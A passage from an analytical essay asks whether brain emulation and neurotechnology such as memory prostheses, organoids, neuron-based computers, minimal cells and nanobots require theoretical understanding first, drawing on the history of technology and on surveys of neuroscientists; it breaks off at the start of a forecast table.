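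Users of these devices learn too. Someone who sees a cursor veering right can aim further left. *Advancements in the application of brain-computer interfaces based on different paradigms* (2025) describes an experiment in which people completely locked in by ALS heard a tone whose pitch followed the firing of their own neurons. They learned to control the firing by listening, so the experimenters didn't have to find out what those neurons normally do.

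### Memory prostheses

An experimental memory prosthesis records from and stimulates the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories. Signals there pass from a region called CA3 to one called CA1. Researchers record both regions while a patient memorises pictures, then fit a model that predicts CA1's spikes from CA3's. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* (2026) reports accurate predictions in eight people with epilepsy. The researchers use the model to find patterns of activity that accompany successful memorising, and stimulate CA1 with those patterns when the patient sees something new. Such a device might bypass damage to CA3 or CA1.

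The designers know the order of the regions and can predict some of the spikes, but they can't read the meaning of the patterns. Results so far are modest. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2024) used fixed patterns meant to help patients remember particular kinds of picture. Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and picture category, with improvements outnumbering declines by almost two to one.

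*Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (2013) may describe the closest anyone has come to transferring a memory signal. Researchers derived stimulation patterns from trained rats and delivered them to other rats, which then did better on a memory task. This suggests that some patterns mean similar things in different brains. But helping rats retain information during a simple task is far from giving an animal a detailed memory of something that never happened to it.

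Decoding speech is much easier than writing a memory. Card and colleagues always had the right answer to train on, because a screen showed the words the man was trying to say. Words can also be broken into known sounds and letters, but nobody has an equivalent list for memories. Researchers might record a pattern of brain activity while someone forms a memory and replay it later, but to write a new memory they would have to know which pattern to compose for that particular brain. Errors would also be harder to catch, because a user can see and correct a wrong word on a screen but may have no way to notice a false memory. Finer hardware, such as the nanobots that Kurzweil expects, would give access to more neurons, but researchers would still need to know what to write.

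The Davis decoder picks up attempts to move the mouth, close to the point where the brain sends commands to muscles, so it doesn't read private thoughts either.

### Do these devices need a partly understood input or output?

A defender of the understanding-first argument can reply that the successful devices all connect where signals enter or leave the brain, and people already know a good deal about those signals. Sound enters the cochlea along a known map, and the motor cortex directs speech movements that produce known phonemes. Memory has no such entry or exit point, and *Advances in neuroprostheses* (2026) calls memory devices "largely exploratory" because researchers do not fully understand how human memory works.

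This reply gives up the literal claim, but what remains is plausible. It fits cochlear implants and speech decoders well.

That explanation fits deep brain stimulation badly. Benabid's electrodes were in the middle of the brain, and nobody could say how the pulses affected the surrounding neurons. But he had a promising target, a setting he could vary, and a tremor that visibly improved when he got the setting right. The speech team had similar advantages, since a wrong word shows up on the screen at once. Memory researchers also know where to aim, but they need many trials to find out whether a stimulation pattern helped, and they can usually test only people who have electrodes in their brains for epilepsy. Slow feedback and scarce patients could explain their modest results just as well as the lack of a theory does.

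Benjamin predicted that ignorance of the brain would hold Neuralink back. This has not come true for cursor control or, on the early evidence, for speech, where the main difficulties have been failing electrodes, drifting signals and surgery. It could still come true for memory. If researchers found the right patterns by trial and error and built a prosthesis that reliably restored people's memories, that would count heavily against the prediction.

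## Biotechnology: grown tissue, minimal cells and nanobots

Electronic implants exchange signals with the brain through at most a few thousand electrodes and leave its tissue as it is. Futurists expect biotechnology to go further by growing new neural tissue, redesigning cells and sending microscopic robots into the brain. In a 2018 interview reprinted in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, Kurzweil calls genes the software of life and claims that people's ability "to understand it, to model it, to simulate it" doubles every year. Linden's distinction between data and insight counts against this claim. A better argument for the futurists is that biotechnologists can often use a living process without understanding it, because the cells already carry it out.

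### How an organoid grows

Most brain organoids start from cells that researchers have taken from a person's skin or blood and reset, so that they can again become almost any type of cell. Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022), in *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, give a recipe for tissue that resembles the human cortex:

1. Move a colony of stem cells into a dish that cells can't stick to, so that they form a floating ball.
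2. For the first five days or so, add two chemicals that block signals which would steer the cells away from becoming neural tissue.
3. From day 6 to day 24, add two proteins that make the young cells multiply.
4. From day 25 to day 42, add two other proteins, which help neurons survive and mature.
5. After that, replace the liquid every four to six days and wait.

None of these steps determines where a neuron goes or which other neurons it connects to. The cells divide, turn into different types, move and form connections in response to each other and to the chemicals around them. Biologists needed to know something about the signals in embryos to find the recipe, but they didn't need a wiring plan.

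Myers told Kurzweil that deriving a brain from a genome would require simulating all of development. Growing brain tissue avoids that problem because real cells do the developing.

Organoids grown in a dish are still far from being brains. They have no blood supply, and the review *Organoids* notes that cells in the middle die for lack of oxygen and nutrients. The surviving neurons stay small and immature.

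### Human tissue in the brains of rats

To get past these limits, Revah and colleagues put organoids into the touch-processing part of the cortex of three- to seven-day-old rats. The rats had no thymus, so their immune systems would not reject human tissue. At that age, a rat's nerve fibres are still growing into the region, so some could also grow into the organoid.

Two months after transplantation, scans showed a surviving organoid in 81% of the rats. The organoids grew ninefold in three months, and the rats' blood vessels grew into them. The transplanted neurons had about six times the total dendrite length of neurons of the same age grown in a dish.

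The human neurons also received signals from the rat. When the team bent the whiskers of anaesthetised rats, about 54% of the identified human neurons fired more. The response was slow, peaking after about 650 milliseconds, whereas a rat's own touch cortex normally starts to respond within about 10 milliseconds.

In another test, the team made the human neurons sensitive to blue light and ran an optical fibre into the transplant. A rat got water if it licked while a blue light was on, but not while a red one was. On the first day the rats licked equally often under both. By day 15, eight of the nine rats had learned to lick more under the blue light. None of nine other rats, whose transplants did not respond to light, learned the difference.

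The organoid supplied a signal, but the rat's brain could have done all the learning, much as a deaf person's brain learns to use the signals from a cochlear implant.

The tissue was also unlike a normal piece of cortex. It contained cell types from several cortical layers, but the cells did not form layers, and inhibitory neurons were missing. About 73% of the recorded cells fired together in bursts of roughly half a second, separated by about two seconds of silence. Revah and colleagues don't know whether this is a normal stage of development or a result of the missing inhibition. They acknowledge that differences in species, timing and position prevent the tissue from forming accurate human circuits.

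Other groups have put organoids into adult animals. *Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair* describes transplants in the visual cortex of adult mice, where many of the human neurons responded to flashing lights and striped patterns. *From Brain Organoids to Translational Neurology* reports responses to visual stimuli in rats with injured visual systems. According to *Brain organoids as models of extracellular vesicle–mediated human neural communication*, midbrain organoids partly restored movement in mice with damage like that of Parkinson's disease.

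The midbrain transplants come closest to tissue that does a brain region's job without anyone fully understanding how. They are probably an easy case, because Parkinson's disease kills cells that supply the neurotransmitter dopamine, and new cells may help just by releasing it, even if their connections are imprecise. A patch of cortex that stored someone's knowledge of French would be much harder to replace.

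Growing tissue can also lead to understanding. Revah and colleagues made organoids from the cells of three people with Timothy syndrome, a severe genetic disorder. The neurons' dendrites branched abnormally in organoids transplanted into a working brain but not in those kept in a dish, so researchers could see this defect only after they had grown and transplanted the tissue.

### Neurons that play Pong

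Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, tried to teach neurons a task without any animal around them. They grew flat layers of cortical neurons, some from mouse embryos and some from human stem cells, on chips covered with electrodes. *Playing Brains*, an ethics paper about the experiment, puts the number of cells at about a million per chip. The team connected each chip to a simple version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to intercept a moving ball. They called the system DishBrain, and it worked like this:

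1. Eight electrodes stimulated the cells. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's height, and the rate of the pulses, from 4 to 40 per second, indicated its distance.
2. Software compared the activity in two sets of areas that the team had chosen beforehand. Activity in one set moved the paddle up, and activity in the other moved it down.
3. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same short, regular burst of pulses.
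4. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable pulses, and the ball set off again in a random direction.

The team based this feedback on the free energy principle, a theory that living systems act to make what they sense more predictable. If the theory is right, neurons should change their activity in ways that avoid the unpredictable pulses, which in this game they can do only by hitting the ball.

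The average rally grew longer during 20-minute sessions in which neurons controlled the paddle. After the first five minutes, both mouse and human neurons did better than three of the controls below. Kidney cells showed no learning.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A chip with liquid but no cells | The electronics favour hits |
| Neurons that receive no information about the ball | Spontaneous activity improves by itself |
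| A paddle that random noise controls | More movement produces more hits |
| Kidney cells on the chip | Any living cells would do |

A second experiment varied what happened after a miss. The cultures improved significantly when they received unpredictable pulses, but not when the team switched off all stimulation for the same length of time or let the ball bounce back as if nothing had happened.

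These controls make it likely that the cells adapted, but their skill was modest. The team counted any rally of more than three hits as long. Human neurons began the session worse than chips with no cells, which makes their improvement look larger. The cultures did not improve significantly from day to day over three days of testing, so there is little sign that they kept what they had learned.

One result also doesn't fit the theory well. The team used disorder in the cells' firing as a measure of surprise. Silence after a miss raised this disorder more than unpredictable pulses did, yet only the unpredictable pulses led to significant improvement. Kagan and colleagues caution that disorder inside the culture need not match disorder in the stimulus. The theory gave the team the idea for the feedback, but the feedback could work even if the theory is wrong. Moser asked for clear hypotheses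 before a large simulation. DishBrain's makers had a hypothesis, but a hypothesis is much less than an understanding of how neurons learn.

The word "sentience" in the paper's title drew most of the criticism. Kagan and colleagues defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. In 2023, Fuat Balcı and other neuroscientists objected in the same journal that the experiment did not justify claims of sentience or intelligence. They have a point about the definition, because a thermostat that adjusts itself to a household's habits might meet it. The dispute matters for how people should treat such cultures, but it doesn't affect whether the paddle hit the ball more often.

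### Neuron computers on sale

Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company behind DishBrain, now sells the CL1, a machine that keeps human neurons alive on a chip. Customers can write programs that stimulate the cells and record their responses, and can also use the cells over the internet. The machine costs $35,000, and its best-known demonstration is running Doom (TechSpot, *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*, 2026).

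In August 2026, a rack of 20 such machines began operating at the National University of Singapore. Tech Times UK's *Singapore Unveils 20-Unit Biological Computer Rack Using About 16 Million Neurons* (2026) implies about 800,000 neurons per machine. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) gives about 200,000, or 4 million in all. The rack's backers hope that neurons can do some of AI's work with much less electricity, but Nexithon Technologies found no published benchmark showing this.

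Cortical Labs and Honda have shown how hard the machines are to use. In *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), neurons steered a simulated creature towards food on a six-by-six grid. Pulses indicated whether the smell of food was strongest ahead, to the left, or elsewhere (to the right or behind). Software converted the neurons' response into a step forward or a turn.

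The hard part was choosing the pulses. The team picked six settings, such as the strength and frequency of the pulses, and tried 1,296 combinations on 26 cultures over about 4,000 hours. Twelve combinations, fewer than 1%, consistently led to learning. With so many attempts, some combinations could seem to work by chance, so the team retested a shortlist of 64 before settling on the twelve. Zhou and colleagues call encoding information for neurons "profoundly difficult", while methods of reading neurons' activity have advanced a good deal. Researchers who build memory prostheses for people face the same imbalance.

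With the twelve best combinations, the neurons outscored a standard learning program given the same number of practice steps. This is a real result about learning from little experience, but the tests allowed at most 150 steps, and programs of that type normally need many more. A programmer could also solve the task with three rules: go forward if the smell is ahead, turn left if it is on the left, and otherwise turn right.

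Two announcements from October 2026 describe harder tasks. *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* (McRae, 2026) reports that organoids about a millimetre wide processed touch signals from Braille characters with up to 83% accuracy when researchers combined several organoids. *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a system of 15 linked CL1s that divided up tasks and did better together at recognising symbols and steering a virtual character.

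To know how much the tissue contributes to scores like these, one would have to compare them with the scores the accompanying software can get on the raw signals. The digital sphinx walked well with a worm's nervous system, which suggests that good performance alone doesn't show how much the biological part contributes.

### Growing and specifying

People can grow neural tissue without understanding how it develops, just as they can grow an oak without knowing botany, but they can't specify the result in detail. They choose the cells, the chemicals and the surroundings, and then have to find out what has grown. Revah and colleagues sequenced their transplants after about eight months to learn which cell types they contained, and found a different set from the one in organoids they had kept in a dish.

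This is enough for some purposes. A researcher who wants human neurons for testing a drug needs the cells to behave like human neurons, and evolution has already produced that behavior. But it is a poor way to get a particular ability. For example, nobody knows which chemicals or surroundings would produce tissue that can do arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues had to search more than a thousand settings to get cells to follow a smell.

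Feedback can shape tissue after it has grown, as training shapes an artificial network. But an engineer can copy a trained network in seconds, run it faster than real time and inspect every weight, whereas a trained culture learns in real time and nobody can copy it. According to Nexithon Technologies, the CL1 keeps its neurons alive for six months. What the neurons learn is held in connections that nobody has measured, and it is lost when they die.

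Growing tissue is even less useful for copying a particular person. An organoid made from a person's skin would have that person's genes, but so would an identical twin, who has none of the person's memories. Growing new tissue can't repeat the chance events and decades of experience that also shaped the original brain.

The result is also hard to check. Researchers can test for specific outcomes they can observe, such as whether a transplant responds to whiskers or a culture hits a ball, but they have no test for whether a piece of grown cortex does everything a natural piece does. Simple tests can also mislead. The transplant in which 54% of neurons responded to whiskers could be mistaken for working touch cortex, but it had no layers or inhibitory neurons.

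### A cell with 149 unexplained genes

Biologists have tried to specify a living thing, though a far simpler one than a brain. In 2010, a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute built the complete genome of a bacterium, *Mycoplasma mycoides*, from chemicals. They put it into a cell of a related species, which lost its own genome and began using the new one. The synthetic genome was an almost exact copy of the natural one, with 901 genes. The team could copy the genes without knowing what they did, but the copy had to be accurate. At one stage, a single wrong letter among more than a million prevented the genome from producing a living cell until the team found the error.

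In *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues then tried to reduce the genome to the genes that a cell needs in the laboratory. For their first design, they used published research on each gene and some early experiments to pick out 440 genes that seemed unnecessary. They deleted these genes and divided the shortened genome into eight segments, then tested each segment by combining it with the other seven-eighths of the working genome. Only one of the eight produced living cells, and those grew poorly.

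One problem was that two genes can do the same essential job. A cell survives the loss of either one, so each looks unnecessary when tested alone, but the cell dies if it loses both. Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time, so they would have missed any backups of this kind. Other genes turned out to be "quasi-essential", which means a cell can live without them but grows slowly.

To find these genes, the team used pieces of DNA that insert themselves into a genome at random and usually disable any gene they land in. They collected about 80,000 colonies of altered bacteria, recorded where the insertions were, let the bacteria multiply for more than 40 generations and recorded the insertions again. If a gene had no insertions in either round, the cells that lost it must have died. If a gene had insertions at first but not later, the cells carrying them had been outgrown by other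 cells.

After three more rounds of designing, building and testing, the team produced a cell with 473 genes, called JCVI-syn3.0. It divides about every three hours, and its genome is smaller than that of any natural organism that can grow on its own. When the team published the result in 2016, they could not assign a specific function to 149 of those genes, or 31%.

Biologists have since explained some of them. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* notes that 79 of the 149 did not at first fit even a broad category. *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life's Mechanism* cites a computer analysis that suggested functions for 66. The latest count is in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (2026). Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues started with 56 protein-coding genes that still had no informative description. They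 compared the proteins' sequences and AlphaFold's predictions of their shapes with those of known proteins, and found useful resemblances for 16.

| Date of count | Genes | What biologists lacked |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 149 | A specific function |
| 2016 | 79 | Even a broad category |
| 2026, before the new analysis | 56 | Any informative description |
| 2026, after it | 40 | Any informative description or new resemblance |

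The number of genes that biologists understand is lower than the last row suggests, because the 16 new results are predictions that still need experiments. Some of these predictions are puzzling. Several of the proteins look like enzymes that have lost their working parts, and others resemble weapons that bacteria use against viruses, although the minimal cell lives in a rich broth with no viruses. After ten years of work, biologists still can't explain dozens of genes in one of the simplest cells in existence.

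Futurists can fairly cite the minimal cell against the understanding-first argument. Its makers built a working genome without knowing what almost a third of its genes do, so for this cell even the component-level version of premise 1 is false. But they made the genome by shortening one that had evolved, rather than composing it from scratch, and a living bacterium supplied the molecular machinery to express it.

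The project is a useful guide to brain emulation. Copying nearly everything worked without much understanding, but using existing knowledge to decide what to leave out mostly failed. Emulators can't copy every molecule in a brain, so they too must decide what to leave out. Hutchison and colleagues recovered from their failed design by trial and error, which was practical because they could build a whole genome in under three weeks and see whether the cells grew. Emulators have no test nearly as quick or clear.

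Craig Venter, who led the institute, told GeekWire in *Syn 3.0 minimal genome cells* that it was "vastly premature to talk about editing the human genome" until scientists know much more. That is too sweeping for a disease with one known faulty gene, which doctors can correct without understanding the rest of the genome. His caution is more reasonable when applied to redesigning human intelligence, which many genes affect.

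### Robots in the capillaries

Kurzweil's most ambitious biological proposal is to scan and extend the brain from within. Linden quotes his forecast that by the late 2020s nanobots will enter the brain through the capillaries, block the signals from a person's senses and replace them with signals from a virtual world. In the Engadget interview, Kurzweil says that in the 2030s nanobots will connect the top layers of the neocortex to a synthetic neocortex in the cloud, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold.

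Linden's objections are mostly about physical space. Kurzweil's nanobot would be seven micrometres wide, about half the width of a typical neuron's cell body. The gaps between brain cells are typically a few hundredths of a micrometre across, so the robot would be over a hundred times too wide to fit. Linden compares it to a Volkswagen Beetle in a multi-storey car park full of large SUVs parked half an inch apart. The gaps also contain protein and sugar structures that carry signals between cells, and a robot that cut through them would destroy the connections it was meant to measure.

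The robot would also need a power source. It would have to avoid the microglia, immune cells that attack and swallow foreign objects in the brain, and do all this without disturbing the activity it was recording. Linden calls these problems enormous, though not unsolvable in principle.

Kurzweil could reply that the robots don't need to leave the capillaries, which pass close to nearly every neuron. That would avoid much of the damage. But capillaries are only about five to ten micrometres wide, and red blood cells bend to get through the narrowest ones. A rigid seven-micrometre robot could block those capillaries. It would also have to detect the state of individual synapses through the capillary wall and the cells beyond it.

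Manufacturing is another obstacle. Kurzweil relies on the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed machines that would build almost anything by placing molecules one at a time. *Machines of Loving Grace* recounts Drexler's 2003 debate with the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley. Smalley argued that pushing two molecules together doesn't make them react in the desired way, any more than pushing two people together makes them fall in love. Kurzweil thought Drexler won, and accused Smalley of reasoning that whatever doesn't exist today is impossible.

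That is a fair complaint about some of Kurzweil's critics, such as Kassan, but Smalley had given a chemical reason. Fraser Stoddart, who won a Nobel Prize for building molecular machines, told Becker that scaling down cars and bicycles to the size of molecules "makes no sense". Heat constantly knocks molecules about, and quantum effects matter, so gears and robot arms are poor models for machines that small. Stoddart still expects doctors to use molecular machines one day.

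In 2025, Becker found no proof of concept for Kurzweil's kind of nanobot. Simpler devices exist, such as the molecules chemists have made that "walk" along a track of DNA. In late 2025, Deblina Sarkar's group at MIT reported attaching tiny wireless chips to immune cells and injecting them into the blood of mice. The cells carried the chips to an inflamed spot in the brain, where near-infrared light from outside powered the chips, which stimulated nearby neurons.

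The MIT devices avoid several of the problems Linden raises. Immune cells carry and disguise the chips, and light powers them. As with organoids, the designers used something cells already do, here travelling to inflamed tissue. But the chips stimulate whatever neurons are near them. They don't scan a brain or connect it to a computer that can add to its thinking.

Nanobots that could safely record from every neuron would be extremely useful to researchers trying to emulate brains, who mainly lack measurements of living brains. But any plan to develop the nanobots on simulated brains faces Becker's circularity objection, and the recordings alone would not explain what the neurons were doing.

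### Which projects biotechnology helps

Biotechnology's most useful contribution is grown tissue. Researchers already have human neurons that live for months, join an animal's circuits and reveal some effects of disease. Grown tissue is also useful for neural interfaces, because a graft can form thousands of living connections with a damaged brain, which no electrode can do. *Using Brain Organoids to Explore Human Neurobiology* reports that transplanted neurons extend long fibres through the host brain. Surgeons would still have to control which connections form, and most of the evidence so far comes from rodents.

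Computers made from living neurons are far behind ordinary ones as functional substitutes for the brain. Trained artificial networks write software and prove theorems, while the best-documented neuron cultures play Pong poorly and find food on a small grid. Living cells may eventually use less electricity or learn some tasks from fewer examples, and that possibility is worth investigating, but someone who wants an intelligent machine has little reason to build it from living cells.

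The biotechnology useful for brain emulation is less spectacular than Kurzweil's. It includes tools that let researchers switch on neurons with light in worms and flies and watch active neurons glow in mice. Biologists made many of these tools with proteins from algae and jellyfish, without needing a theory of the brain. The tools provide some of the measurements of neurons that emulation requires. Neither these tools nor a perfect recipe for growing a human cortex would provide a way to copy one person's memories into new tissue.

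## The history of technology and the opinions of neuroscientists

Inventors have often built things that worked long before anyone could explain them, and AI is the latest example. Other inventions would have been impossible without a theory. Comparing what the inventors knew in each case gives some idea of whether a copied brain would need a theory first.

### Steam, vaccination and ether

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen's steam engine began pumping water out of an English coal mine. Steam filled a cylinder, cold water condensed it, and the atmosphere pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. Scientists already knew that air has weight and that condensing steam leaves a vacuum, though historians disagree about how much of their work Newcomen had read. James Watt greatly improved the engine in the 1760s after measuring how much steam it wasted, although nobody had a correct theory of heat until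 around 1850.

Edward Jenner knew little about why vaccination worked. Country people said that milkmaids who had caught cowpox, a mild disease, did not get smallpox. In 1796 Jenner scratched material from a milkmaid's cowpox sore into a boy's arm, later exposed him to smallpox, and found that he stayed well. Biologists did not discover viruses until the 1890s.

In 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient in a Boston hospital, and a surgeon operated on the patient's neck apparently without causing pain. Doctors knew that ether dulled pain, partly because people inhaled it for fun at parties, but they did not know that the brain consists of separate cells. Researchers have since identified several proteins that anaesthetics act on, but they still disagree about how acting on these proteins removes consciousness.

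These cases show that premise 1 is not a general law of technology. But none of the three inventors copied anything complicated. Morton altered a working brain, as the inventors of deep brain stimulation did, and the brain recovered by itself when the ether wore off.

### The bomb and the transistor

Nobody could have invented the atomic bomb by accident. Physicists learned in 1938 and 1939 that a uranium nucleus can split and release more neutrons when a neutron hits it. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that about a pound of a rare uranium isotope would explode. Their figure was far too low, but it led the British government to take the idea seriously. Without a calculation of this kind, no government would have paid for the enormous factories that separated the isotope. The Americans trusted their theory enough to drop a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing the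 complete design.

Even the designers of the atomic bomb did not understand everything about it. Physicists had no full theory of the force that holds a nucleus together until the 1970s, so the designers measured how readily each kind of nucleus absorbs neutrons or splits, and put the results into their equations. In 1944 they were surprised to find that plutonium from reactors split spontaneously too often for their first plutonium design, and they had to invent another.

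The transistor also depended on theory, though less neatly. By the early 1930s physicists had used quantum mechanics to explain how electrons move through semiconductors. William Shockley of Bell Labs used this theory to design an amplifier in 1945, but it failed. His colleague John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the effect. While investigating this, Bardeen and Walter Brattain made the first working transistor in 1947. Only later research established how current flowed through it. Shockley then worked out a better type on paper, and Bell Labs had built working examples by 1951.

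### The Wright brothers' measurements

Both sides can claim the aeroplane. Mathematicians were only beginning to explain why wings produce lift when the Wright brothers flew in 1903, and the brothers did not use their theory. They did use a formula for how much lift to expect:

*L* = *k* × *S* × *V*² × *C*

Here *L* is the lift in pounds, *S* is the wing's area in square feet, *V* is its speed in miles per hour, and *C* depends on its shape and angle. The usual value of the constant *k* was 0.005. After their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they expected, the brothers concluded that *k* was closer to 0.0033. For a wing of 300 square feet at 20 miles per hour, with *C* at 0.5, the old constant gives 300 pounds of lift and the corrected one gives 198. A glider and pilot weighing 240 pounds together would fly if the old constant were right, but not with the corrected one.

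That autumn the brothers built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift and drag of up to 200 model wings. Their next glider flew well. They also treated a propeller as a rotating wing and used the tunnel data to design it. They had no theory of why a wing generates lift, but they could predict what a given wing would do, and they had tested the parts before they built the aircraft.

Samuel Langley, a rival of the Wright brothers, flew an unmanned steam-powered model for more than half a mile in 1896. His full-size, piloted version crashed into the Potomac twice in late 1903. A design that works on a small scale can fail on a large one, so methods that work for fly brains might not work for human ones.

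Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which are functional substitutes for birds. A language model can finish a person's sentence without sharing the brain's architecture. A closer parallel to brain emulation would be an exact mechanical sparrow, which nobody has built.

### Cheap trials and visible failures

The economic historian Joel Mokyr calls the knowledge on which a technique rests its "epistemic base". In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he argues that this base can be as narrow as knowing only that the technique works. A technique with a narrow base may be extremely useful, but people find it hard to improve or adapt to new purposes, and they waste effort on ideas that a better theory would rule out. For example, after Jenner's success against smallpox, almost ninety years passed before Louis Pasteur vaccinated a person against rabies, and by then scientists knew that germs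 cause disease.

A working technique may not lead to an explanation soon, either. Astronomers used Ptolemy's circles to predict the positions of the planets for a thousand years without a correct explanation of their motion, and Anthony Zador warns in an essay in The Transmitter that AI now offers neuroscience "the same deal".

Mokyr's account helps explain why Newcomen needed less theory than the bomb's designers did. Inventors can make up for a narrow base of knowledge with trial and error if trials are cheap and failures are easy to see.

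| Project | Cost of another trial | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Steam pump | A repair or a new part | Water stays in the mine |
| Ether | One dose | The patient feels the knife |
| Glider | A new wing and a windy beach | The glider sinks |
| Atomic bomb | Months of output from huge factories | A lump that is too small does not explode |
| Deep brain stimulation | Seconds, once the electrodes are in place | The tremor continues |
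| Emulated mouse brain | A software change, or another scanned brain | No agreed test |

It also helps if each mistake causes a separate fault. Suppose a working copy of a brain depends on ten yes-or-no choices about which details to include. If every wrong choice causes its own visible fault, the makers can fix the mistakes one at a time, with about ten corrections at most. If the copy fails until all ten choices are right, they may have to try 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

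That might be manageable if each attempt only required changing the software. But if the scan left out a necessary detail, the makers would have to scan another brain. Schons estimates that after the first mouse connectome, each additional one would cost tens of millions of dollars, so a thousand would cost more than $10 billion.

By this comparison, emulating a human brain looks like building the atomic bomb without the physics, because trials would be expensive and nobody has a theory that could replace most of them. Neural interfaces for movement and speech are more like ether or the steam pump. Emulations of worms, flies and fish could teach researchers rules that apply to larger brains, as wind tunnel tests on small wings did for full-size ones, if the rules hold at both scales. The Wrights could check whether their wind tunnel results held at full size within a year, by flying a glider.

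### Failures that nobody remembers

Lists of inventions that worked without a theory are misleading, because people remember the successes and forget most of the failures. Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold, and inventors of perpetual-motion machines built many wheels that were meant to turn forever but stopped.

A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose that inventors make 1,000 attempts without a theory and 10 succeed, while 20 attempts guided by a theory produce 5 successes. A historian who studies only the 15 successes will find that two-thirds of them needed no theory, even though an attempt with a theory was 25 times as likely to succeed. Nobody has counted the real failures, so we cannot use history to estimate the odds for brain emulation.

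A single success without understanding refutes premise 1, however many failures have been forgotten. But selection bias is a problem for futurists who go further and infer from steam engines and vaccines that a copied brain is likely.

Critics also choose their examples selectively. The atomic bomb and the transistor are famous cases in which theory led to a working device, but physicists have understood the basic reactions of nuclear fusion since the 1930s, and there is still no commercial fusion power station. A theory of the brain might likewise leave engineers with decades of work.

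### What neuroscientists believe about memory and uploading

Neuroscientists know the obstacles to emulation better than historians do, and researchers have recently begun to survey their opinions. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024, and 230 finished the questionnaire. Thirty-three of the 312 had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories. The other 279 came from the lists of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

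About 70% of the neuroscientists surveyed agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. Respondents agreed much less about the details, though most thought that reading a memory from a preserved brain would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual molecules, which an ordinary connectome does not record.

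The survey then asked about an animal brain preserved perfectly, first with chemical fixatives and then with cold. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that such a brain would contain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

A harder question was whether anyone could in theory use the preserved brain to make an emulation that reproduced the animal's memory-based behaviour. The median estimate was 40% with recordings only from other animals of the species, and 62% with recordings taken from the same animal before it died. Respondents gave emulation a substantial chance even though they could not agree on what a memory is made of. That is hard to reconcile with a strict view that understanding must come first, unless they assumed that somebody would work out the details beforehand.

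A much larger survey of 2,657 neuroscientists found more doubt (Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues, *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience*, 2026). Only 22% agreed that neuroscience will achieve "mental uploading", defined in the question as transferring a human's mental activity to a synthetic device. The median respondent thought that scientists had understood 30% of the brain, though it is unclear what would count as 30%.

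In the same survey, 54% agreed that advances in neuroscience will enable people to fully understand the human being. Since only 22% expected uploading, at least about a third of respondents expected full understanding without endorsing uploading. Many neuroscientists apparently don't think understanding a mind is enough to copy one.

Navarro-Peña and colleagues contrast their 22% with the 62% from the memory survey, but the 22% is a share of people and the 62% is a median probability. If every neuroscientist thought uploading had a 40% chance, the median probability would be 40%, and perhaps nobody would agree that it will happen. The 62% was also conditional on having an ideally preserved brain and recordings from the living animal.

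Doctors are more sceptical than the neuroscientists in the memory survey. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, asked 334 American physicians about a patient whose brain was intact down to its synapses and key molecules. The median estimate was a 25.5% chance that the brain still held enough of the patient's memory and personality for revival to be possible one day. One doctor commented, "It's very difficult to restore something we don't understand." The comment is more convincing for a brain that needs repairing or rebuilding than for a living brain, in which anaesthetists restore consciousness every day without understanding it.

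### Forecasts of a human emulation

The best-known date for a human emulation comes from a computer model that is now twelve years old. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, assumed that an emulation needs enough affordable computing power, a scanner that can capture a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. It arrives when the last of the three does:

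*T*(emulation) = max(*T*(hardware), *T*(scanning), *T*(neuroscience))

Sandberg drew random values for each date and repeated this 100,000 times. For example, serious work on scanning began at some point within 30 years and then took about a decade. The time needed for neuroscience was much more uncertain. Of the runs that produced an emulation, half did so by 2064, and the middle half did so between 2053 and 2080.

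Neuroscience arrived last in 35% of the runs and hardware in 56%. When Sandberg used older data on computer prices, neuroscience arrived last in 51%. In the model, understanding is therefore a separate requirement that faster computers can't meet. Sandberg also warns that if neuroscience is the last requirement, success could come suddenly after a long period with no apparent progress.

The inputs were mostly Sandberg's own guesses, according to the paper, and the date assumes that emulation is possible at all. People who repeat the date can leave out that assumption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives a probability of about 50% by 2064 without stating the assumption, and attributes the figure to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap.

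Later forecasts disagree by decades. The memory survey asked respondents for the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody would have emulated a worm, a mouse and a human. The median answers at 50% were 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. For a human, the median answers at 10% and 90% were 2075 and 2200. Respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125, so the 2125 date is less precise than it looks. *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, shows a combined estimate of November 2073.

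| Forecast | Basis | Human emulation |
|---|---|---|
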